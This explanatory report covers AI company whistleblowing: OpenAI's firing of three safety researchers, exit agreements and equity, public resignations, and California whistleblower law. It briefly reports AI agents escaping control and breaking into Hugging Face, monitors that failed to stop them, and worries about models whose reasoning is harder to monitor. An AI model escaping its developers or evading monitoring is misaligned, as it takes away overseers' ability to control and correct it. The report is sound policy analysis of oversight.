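One would expect the opposite if a busy hotline were simply a sign of a badly behaved company. Stubben and Welch argue that managers who hear about problems early can fix them before they reach a court. But companies that encourage reports may also be better run in other ways, and the study can't fully separate the two. The result is also an average over many thousands of reports, many of them about personnel matters, so an engineer can't use it to predict what her own report about a dangerous model will achieve.

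In the survey by the Institute of Business Ethics, 71% of people who raised concerns were satisfied with the outcome, up from 62% in 2021, and 28% were dissatisfied. Yet 46% said they had suffered retaliation or some other personal disadvantage, so at least 18% were disadvantaged but not dissatisfied with the outcome.

Davis described whistleblowing as usually futile and ruinous, as did Martin and Rifkin. They were writing about people who defied their employers, often in public, whereas most of the concerns in these surveys probably went no further than a manager. Their account and the surveys can both be right if employers handle most complaints tolerably well but fight hard over those that threaten them. A warning that could delay a major AI release is more likely to be one they fight.

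### What AI company staff expect

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of AI staff, has interviewed current and former employees of frontier developers and developed a survey of insiders with Coventry University. According to its appeal to the companies, *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, many interviewees don't know, understand or trust the internal reporting channels. One felt uncomfortable even asking about them. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", similar to what federal employees described.

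Quotations can't show how common such views are, and people who distrust their employer may be more willing to talk to a campaign group. The pattern is still plausible because it combines the two reasons that silent employees elsewhere give most often. It also suggests that a company with a sound reporting policy could still receive few reports if its staff think that looking up the policy will mark them as troublemakers.

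A separate AIWI review of six named whistleblowers in AI and technology found that all had tried internal channels before going outside the company, and that the company changed something in every case. The changes were sometimes modest. Microsoft updated some safety features of an image generator after Shane Jones complained about violent and sexualised pictures, but kept it on the market. These six publicly named people are an even more selective group than Beri and Baker's 30.

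Better figures will be hard to collect if employers resist. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after the group ran a campaign asking the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblower channels.

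## What happens when AI staff raise problems inside the company or with outside evaluators?

Two OpenAI employees warned executives about weak monitoring months before the Hugging Face break-in, and the executives put the release schedule first. Three others, two of whom helped investigate the break-in, lost their jobs in October 2026 after a dispute about their contacts with outsiders.

### The warnings about testing

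The first two employees almost certainly sent their warnings, because The New York Times, which published the story on 29 September 2026, saw the emails. The claim that no extra security followed comes from the employees, who were not authorised to speak publicly. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, acknowledged that the company needed to improve its security practices faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development.

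It is harder to say whether the executives could have prevented the break-in by listening to the two employees. A monitoring tool did raise an alert on 27 June, and the staff who examined it let the test continue, so more alerts might have changed nothing. But OpenAI said in late October that its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the incident (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). People who build a monitor after an incident know what to look for, so the replay probably overstates how well the monitors would have worked at the time. Even so, it suggests that the two employees were right about what was missing.

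Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar complained in a letter of 29 October that OpenAI had not mentioned the employees' warnings in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*, which summarises NDTV reporting, employees told managers and the board before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 that people with access to the source code could read technical details of projects they didn't work on. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls. One source told NDTV that a senior executive moved a quarter of the production division's engineers to security work in August 2026. If that is right, the break-in led within weeks to a change that years of internal reports had not brought about.

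California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he accuses the company of having "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI company had found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. If the case goes ahead, the state may obtain internal emails that show what the executives knew and why they decided as they did.

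### Three researchers and a leak inquiry

The October case began with a worry about how models reason. Since late 2024 OpenAI has offered reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought and read it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. OpenAI's staff used the chain of thought to investigate what the agents had done at Hugging Face. A model that did more of its reasoning without writing it down might be more capable but would be harder for its developers to check.

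In a 2025 paper with co-authors from several AI companies, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had argued for preserving the chain of thought. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Hindustan Times reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, describes what happened when they pushed for this at OpenAI.

In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid building more opaque models. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before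 sharing a copy.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the break-in, so he had reason to talk to Greenblatt, whom METR had contracted to help examine the logs. They communicated through OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Inside the company, Korbak argued that METR wasn't getting enough access. Mia Glaese, a vice president responsible for research and safety, wanted to make sure outside groups couldn't see OpenAI's intellectual property.

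On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", though he too worried about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Hindustan Times reports that, according to Balesni, the investigators suspected Greenblatt was behind the leak and wanted to read the three researchers' Signal messages to him. They found that some of the researchers had set these messages to disappear.

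About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October. Korbak says the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and Wang says it accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email.

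Korbak, Wang and Balesni sent a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups, and published it on 8 October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they urged the company to stop making its models harder to monitor and to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators. They also asked it to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

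OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond anything the letter described. They also said the company had never fired anyone for raising concerns, and that they agreed with the letter about keeping models monitorable.

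### What the two sides agree on

Both sides agree on the central events. Korbak used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, and OpenAI says it had not approved the app. Wang opened a sensitive email addressed to an executive. Both sides also agree that contact with outside evaluators was part of safety work at OpenAI, and that all three employees had argued for safety measures before the company fired them.

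They disagree about whether any confidential information left the company. All three researchers deny sharing any with outsiders. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies leaking any to The Information. Korbak and colleagues add that they had no reason to leak the story, because it damaged their attempt to get rival companies to agree on limits. That is a fair reason to doubt a deliberate leak, but it doesn't rule out an accidental one.

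The disappearing messages don't settle the question. Korbak calls the setting a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and someone discussing a break-in by AI agents has good reason not to keep a permanent record on a phone. But the setting also removes evidence that could have cleared him. OpenAI says his use of Signal was not the only reason for the firings, but does not say what the other reasons were.

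Wang's case is the hardest to follow. She says she once had permission to see the executive's inbox, had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and reported the email within minutes of opening it. OpenAI's spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the access itself wasn't the problem. The spokeswoman may have meant that Wang misused what she read, which Wang denies, or that the company had a different complaint.

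In a statement to NPR, whose article KJZZ republished, OpenAI said that the three researchers it fired had violated policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, in The Hans India, also quotes the company as referring to a "pattern of misconduct". OpenAI hasn't published the policies, the dates or a description of the information. In their letter, the researchers mention a rumour inside the company about a shared board-level memo and say that nobody had put the allegation to them. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence. They also asked it to promise not to fire staff who share safety information.

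The researchers predicted that OpenAI might use the firings as an excuse to drop METR, but it did not. Later in October, the company announced that METR and Redwood researchers had tested its safety systems, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators. This is some evidence against the theory that OpenAI fired the three employees to keep evaluators out altogether, but it may still have wanted to control what its staff told evaluators.

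Balesni wrote that part of him wished the firing was the result of a badly run investigation, paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer. OpenAI had reason to fear leaks. On 13 October the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive meeting room.

### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI had fired safety staff over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was on a team studying how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the same team. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* notes that it was unclear what the company thought they had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

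Aschenbrenner's defence differs from the one the researchers gave in 2026. He agreed he had shared a document but disputed that it was sensitive, so an outsider would need to read the document and the company's rules to judge him. Internal politics may also have been a motive. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who had reportedly played a key part in the attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive the previous November.

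In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. According to the radio station KFGO, the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, an accusation she called "absolutely false". The stated reason did not involve disclosing information. OpenAI would struggle to publish its evidence without exposing the colleague who complained, and the executive would find it hard to disprove an accusation whose details are private.

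### Why outsiders can't easily judge

A manager who fires a researcher may sincerely believe that the researcher broke a rule and also be glad to lose a critic. The most useful evidence would be how the company treats people who break the same rule without criticising it. If dozens of OpenAI engineers discussed work on Signal with disappearing messages and kept their jobs, the explanation about information rules would look weak. OpenAI questioned other people in its leak inquiry, but it hasn't said who they were, what it found on their phones or whether it punished them.

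The fact that all three of the people fired worked on safety is weak evidence of a purge, because safety staff are also the people most likely to break rules about outside contact. As an invented example, suppose that 50 of a company's 1,000 researchers work with outside safety groups, and that half of those 50 use an unapproved app for outside contact, compared with 1% of the other researchers. A fair inquiry would catch 25 of the 50 and about 10 of the other 950. If the company then picked three of these offenders at random, all three would come from the group of 50 more than a third of the time.

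The timing of the firings is also ambiguous. On 12 September Altman endorsed giving evaluators "employee-like access". Koch (2026) points out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's president signed a White House accord on outside evaluation about two weeks later, and that the firings followed within two days. Koch and his co-authors, who support AI whistleblowers, see the timing as hypocritical, but a company about to let more outsiders in might also become stricter about leaks.

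Vague rules make sincere disagreement more likely. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still writing its policies on outside contact during the Hugging Face investigation, whereas OpenAI calls the policies it enforced "clear". Both could be right if OpenAI had a clear general ban on sharing secrets but unclear exceptions for evaluators. Balesni says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, but outsiders would need to see the wording of that permission to tell whether it covered what he sent.

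Employers also usually keep personnel records private, which protects employees as well as companies. OpenAI gave this as a reason not to argue the case in public, though it had already publicly alleged a serious breach of trust. It has not published its evidence. The researchers have given a much more detailed account and invited the company to put its specific concerns to them in writing. This makes their account easier to check, although people who dispute a dismissal choose which details to tell.

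### Rules for talking to evaluators

Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. This is secondhand evidence, but it seems plausible under the model of one person's choice. Suppose an employee thinks that telling an evaluator about a problem carries a 5% risk of losing $20 million and would benefit the public by $23 million on average. She speaks if she gives other people's interests at least 4% as much weight as her own. If the firings lead her to put the risk at 20%, the required weight rises to 17%. The firings can raise her estimate even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because she doesn't know what the three did wrong. If she knew that they had broken a rule she follows, she would have less reason to change her estimate.

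In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, an outside evaluator, access like an employee's. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

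A month later OpenAI agreed terms with Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. The two sets of terms differ most in how they treat ordinary employees.

| Question | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Who can talk to the evaluators? | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Only authorised employees can discuss confidential matters |
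| What can the company withhold? | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information it considers impractical to share for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Who controls the findings? | METR publishes them; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Apollo publishes them; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Can the evaluator object publicly? | Yes, without revealing the redacted material | Yes, by explaining how limits affect its conclusions |

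An engineer at Anthropic who feared that a release would help criminals shut down hospital computers could apparently show METR her test results, since they fall outside the categories that the company withholds. If she worked at OpenAI and contacted Apollo without being on the approved list, Apollo's staff would have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI would therefore learn of her attempt to consult an outsider before she had explained the danger. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, but that doesn't help someone who wants to keep her name from her managers.

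Apollo also faces limits on how it can use what employees say. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a term under which Apollo can't publish information from staff discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is sensible because an employee may be mistaken. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

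The three OpenAI researchers in the October case were worried about model architectures, a subject that Anthropic's terms keep from METR because of the risk of leaks. An Anthropic employee with the same worry could not explain the design to the evaluators. A better rule might let her describe the consequence without revealing the method, for example by saying that a planned model writes down far less of its reasoning. METR also wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would protect an employee who is willing to talk but afraid of her manager.

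Rules for staff should also specify which apps employees may use and whether disappearing messages are allowed. An employee who is unsure whether she can share a document needs a named person who will answer quickly and in writing, because an investigation may last only days, as METR's first one at OpenAI did. Written answers also protect the company. If OpenAI and Balesni had a record of what he was allowed to send to Greenblatt, they could check it against what he sent.

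OpenAI's research leaders promised to be "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith, but employees can't rely on that unless they know who decides what good faith is. Evaluators have already had to think about slips, because a leak could lose them their access. METR gives every unreleased model a codename, which its staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean, and encourages staff to flag possible lapses in a dedicated channel (METR, 2026). An AI company could also encourage reporting by treating a promptly reported slip differently from a concealed one. If Wang's account is accurate, her report to the executive would have counted in her favour under such a rule.

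By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing publicly about access. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the entire scope of the evaluation as part of one model's training. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access, which was only initial, and that Apollo could ask for more, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Neither side publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused. A published list of Apollo's requests and OpenAI's answers would let outsiders judge the complaint without seeing any secrets.

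## What does it cost AI staff to leave and speak in public?

OpenAI fired three researchers in October 2026, but other AI staff have resigned and then spoken publicly. How much this cost them depended mostly on their shares.

### How shares tie people to a company

OpenAI was on course to spend about $6 billion on paying staff in shares in 2025, nearly half its projected revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI drops equity waiting period to encourage risk-taking*. An employee's shares usually vest in instalments over several years. Many companies add a cliff, an initial period, usually a year, when nothing vests, so anyone who leaves during it gets no shares. OpenAI cut its cliff to six months in April 2025 and dropped it that December, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). The aim was to let new staff take risks without fearing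 dismissal before their first shares arrived, according to Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025). OpenAI was probably thinking of ambitious projects, but the change also makes it cheaper to resign early in protest.

Suppose a researcher has $4.8 million of shares that vest over four years, or $100,000 a month, with a six-month cliff. At the end of the sixth month she receives the first $600,000 at once. The table compares leaving two months before that date with leaving two months after it, assuming the share price stays the same.

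| | Leaves after 4 months | Leaves after 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Shares for the months she has worked | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| Shares she keeps | $0 | $800,000 |
| Shares she keeps if the company takes them from anyone who won't promise silence | $0 | $0 |
| Shares she would gain by staying two more months | $600,000 | $200,000 |

In both cases she also gives up at least $4 million in later shares, but those are pay for work she hasn't done yet, and another employer may pay her as much.

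At four months, leaving costs her $400,000 whether or not she speaks. At eight months, she can leave with everything she has earned, but speaking could cost her $800,000 if the company makes silence a condition of keeping it. Someone who leaves before the vesting cliff has no shares that the company could threaten to take back. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a LessWrong post that Adam Scholl co-wrote, one former OpenAI employee who left before the cliff said they had never been under a non-disparagement agreement.

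Staff at a private company can usually turn vested shares into cash only when the company arranges a sale. When OpenAI's staff sold shares to the investor SoftBank in December 2024, each could sell up to $10 million of shares they had received more than two years earlier, and current employees had priority over former ones (Fortune, 2024). The researcher who left after eight months would have had to wait for a later sale. Anthropic's sale in early 2026 would have excluded her too, since it required at least a year's service (Outlook Business, *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*).

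A stock market listing loosens these limits slowly. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Staff could sell 10% on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must fix the number, price and date of each sale in advance, and many must then wait 60 days. The limits on early sales also cover former employees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Someone who resigns and issues a public warning may therefore still hold most of her shares when investors react.

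### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit papers

Daniel Kokotajlo stood to lose vested shares when he left OpenAI. He had joined in 2022 to forecast AI progress, and in 2023 he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety". Altman claimed to agree, but Kokotajlo saw little change, according to a New York Times article reprinted in the NZ Herald. He resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the standard exit papers, which included a promise not to criticise OpenAI.

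Daniel Kokotajlo valued his vested shares at about $1.7 million, while AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* gives nearly $2 million. He told simeon_c, a LessWrong user who had proposed raising money to reward him, that the shares were probably at least 85% of his family's wealth. On his figures, losing them would have left the family with roughly $300,000.

Kokotajlo had no particular criticism ready, but he wrote that he wanted to be able to criticise the company later. He also wrote that media attention scared him a bit and that he didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it. He had risked most of what he owned to be free to give his opinion, but he was still under the confidentiality agreement from when he joined, so he gained no new right to reveal what he had seen.

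The agreement he refused was unusually strict. It lasted for life, made anyone who broke it liable for all the damage OpenAI might suffer, and forbade people to reveal its terms. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimates that more than 500 people may have signed. Because signers couldn't mention the agreement, outsiders could easily assume they had no complaints.

Kokotajlo could talk about the agreement because he hadn't signed it. He confirmed his refusal on LessWrong on 11 May 2024, and on 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox. OpenAI contacted him within three hours, according to AIWI. In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Altman then wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He also said he hadn't known about the threat to equity. According to Gizmodo,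 documents leaked to Vox suggest that he had known, because he and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat.

Within a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former staff from old ones unless the clauses were mutual, according to NBC Los Angeles. Kokotajlo therefore appears to have kept his shares. One former employee noticed that the agreement still forbade mentioning the agreement itself, and asked OpenAI for permission before telling anyone about the release.

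Anthropic had used non-disparagement agreements too. McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote in July 2024 that the company had never tied them to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said it had begun removing them on 1 June and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. He also said that some agreements had been unclear about whether signers could mention them, which he regretted. A critic replied that the agreements they had seen plainly forbade it.

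Neel Nanda signed one of these secret agreements when he left Anthropic in 2022 after six months. He had no shares to lose, and the company paid him cash. He later thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak. After Anthropic released him, he said he was broadly a fan of the company, though he worried it was speeding up the race to build more capable models.

Dropping these clauses may have freed fewer people to speak than expected. A former OpenAI employee who later worked at METR wrote that confidentiality agreements were a bigger obstacle, since they already cover anything a person saw inside the company. The former employee also mentioned informal pressure, such as a company making life harder for a critic's friends who still work there. The changes also rest on promises that the companies could reverse where no law voids such clauses.

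### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter to AI companies. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Nanda, who had moved to Google DeepMind, and Ramana Kumar, who had left it. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

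It asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity.
2. They would give current and former staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let staff raise concerns about risks with those bodies and with the public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
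4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

The fourth principle goes furthest, because it would let an employee break a confidentiality agreement if she judged that the other routes had failed. The signatories accepted that staff should start with the anonymous route once a company had an adequate one, but wanted them to be free to go straight to the public until then. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

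All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, and Kokotajlo said they feared retaliation. Nanda was the only current employee of any company to give his name, and he still leads a team at Google DeepMind. Of the other named signatories, AIWI says William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler now work at Anthropic, Jacob Hilton runs the Alignment Research Center, and Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI. So a researcher with a good reputation can criticise an AI company in public and still find work in the field, though that may not be true of the people who stayed anonymous.

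### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon trained models at OpenAI from 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026 because he thought it was more open about safety, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. After the Hugging Face incident, he told his managers about his concerns and considered a safety job there, but decided that even that job would make him "complicit in the race". He consulted Kokotajlo, who told him resigning was right. On 8 September he announced on X that he had quit and that neither company was acting responsibly. His post had more than 115 million views by the next evening.

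Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and his first shares would have vested after six, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still held OpenAI equity, which might gain value from a warning that hurt only Anthropic but would lose value from one that hurt the whole industry. Since he accused both companies, profit is an unlikely motive.

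Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make the company cut corners later. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon never called either company's safety work fake. Coxon thought it was inadequate given the pressure on it, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

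Some senior colleagues agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to make superintelligent AI safe. He also said that current models pose a relatively low risk, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote that more senior people tend to be more concerned.

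Huamani (2026) notes in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that sceptics see AI companies' warnings about their own technology as a way of making the products seem all-powerful. That explanation fits a chief executive preparing to sell shares better than a researcher who gave up his shares and wants development to slow down. Still, a sincere person can pick up an exaggerated view from colleagues, and Coxon himself told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

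*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes an earlier week of public resignations at both companies, in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, published a letter warning that the world faced several connected crises. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and argued in The New York Times against its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Readers could judge Hitzig's complaint because the decision was public. Sharma's and Coxon's warnings were much broader, so readers had to rely more on the two men's judgement.

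### What happened next

Altman told employees that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down if its rivals did too, according to The Irish Times. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the effort.

Senator Ted Cruz called Coxon's posts "highly concerning", and Representative Ted Lieu called them "exhibit number 739" for passing the AI Kill Switch Act. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with leading three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same legislation.

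That probably gives Coxon too much credit. The Kill Switch bill dated from July, and Cruz and Bernie Sanders were already working on separate AI legislation. OpenAI had put its largest planned training run on hold before he resigned, and both companies had disclosed break-ins by their own models. His posts may have affected the timing more than the direction. After reading them, staff at several companies urged their executives to pause development, and researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own warnings within days.

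On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council, whose speaker, Julie Menin, wanted to pass a package of AI laws. He said nobody knew how to control any AI system yet, and that a proposed "kill switch" might help for a while but development had to slow down, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. He also thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. When Menin asked the companies to quantify the risk of a catastrophe, Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that even a 1% chance would be unacceptable, according to Dugan, in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*.

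### How much a resignation proves

A warning is more credible when the speaker risks or gives up something to make it, because someone who didn't believe it would have little reason to do so. Kokotajlo's refusal is a strong example, since he risked most of his family's wealth. Coxon's sacrifice is harder to measure without knowing the value of the shares he gave up or of the OpenAI equity he kept. Mills contrasts Coxon with researchers who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with vested shares. Publicity can also bring a critic influence and job offers, which offset some of the loss.

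A personal sacrifice is good evidence that someone is sincere, but much weaker evidence that they are right. Because so many people work on AI, a few of the most worried will resign even if the danger is modest. Suppose each of 1,000 researchers has a 1 in 500 chance of resigning publicly in a given year if the danger is modest, and a 1 in 200 chance if it is grave. The chance of at least one resignation that year is 86% if the danger is modest and 99% if it is grave. An outsider who began with even odds and learned only that somebody had resigned should raise the chance of grave danger from 50% to about 53%.

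The number of resignations would be more informative, since an outsider should expect two if the danger is modest and five if it is serious. Agreement from people who stay is also useful. Hubinger's reply is probably better evidence than Coxon's post, because Hubinger leads the relevant research and was admitting a weakness in his own team's work.

Kokotajlo also drew attention to exit papers that others could check. Reporters obtained them, and OpenAI changed them less than two weeks after his comment. Coxon, by contrast, gave an opinion about where competition would lead. Confidentiality agreements stop some critics from showing their evidence, but Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. This makes his warning more honest but less useful as evidence about the company.

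Resignations also remove cautious people from the company. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI by mid-May 2024, two of them reportedly fired. That August, Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the staff who had worked on AI's long-term risks were gone (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Each departure leaves those who remain with fewer allies, so resignations that are individually reasonable can together make the company less cautious.

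Some of these people had little influence left to lose. Jan Leike, who resigned in May 2024, had led a team that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power, but he said the team was struggling to get enough. Kokotajlo had already made his case to Altman without much result. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and worked on making models more capable, so his departure probably slowed the company's research more than it reduced its caution. Hubinger, who leads a safety team and has criticised Anthropic's readiness while working there, would give up far more influence by leaving.

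## What does the law protect?

The former employees whom OpenAI and Anthropic released from non-disparagement agreements depend on the companies keeping their word. A statute can protect people whether or not their employer agrees, but many American statutes protect only those who report illegal conduct, and much of what AI staff fear is legal.

### The parts of a whistleblower statute

No single federal statute covers all private-sector whistleblowers, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Separate federal laws cover workers in particular industries, such as railways and food. Other employees depend on state statutes, or on judges who may decide that a dismissal went against public policy.

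Most of the people who build frontier models work in California, which has a general whistleblower law. Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024) covers any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that she is reporting a violation of a statute or regulation, even if she turns out to be wrong. She can report it to a government agency, someone with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation. Her employer can't retaliate against her for reporting the violation or refusing to take part in it. If it does, she can receive a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation on top of other remedies, and a court can make the employer pay her legal fees.

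A claim can fail on any one of these points. The engineer whose company is about to release a system that might help criminals shut down hospital computers has test results, a reasonable belief and many officials she could call. But the release breaks no law, so this statute doesn't protect her.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature partly filled that gap with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law forbids frontier AI developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It also forbids contracts that prevent such reports.

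A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight; or
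- escape the control of its developer or user.

The engineer would struggle to qualify for protection. A covered employee is one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, and she may only have helped to build the system. The harm to patients would also have to be large enough. If criminals direct the attack on the hospitals, it may involve too much human oversight to count.

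She has a better chance of protection if the company has violated SB 53. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, and no frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. If her company promised in its framework to hold back any model with results like these, the release would be illegal and she could report it. A colleague outside the safety team could report it too, because California's general law protects any employee who reports a violation. This gives companies a reason to make few, vague commitments, which are harder to violate.

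Under SB 53, a covered employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. California's Office of Emergency Services is not on the list, even though companies must send it their incident reports. An employee worried about a danger that breaks no law would be safer going to the attorney general, whose office has a whistleblower hotline. The hotline's staff must keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

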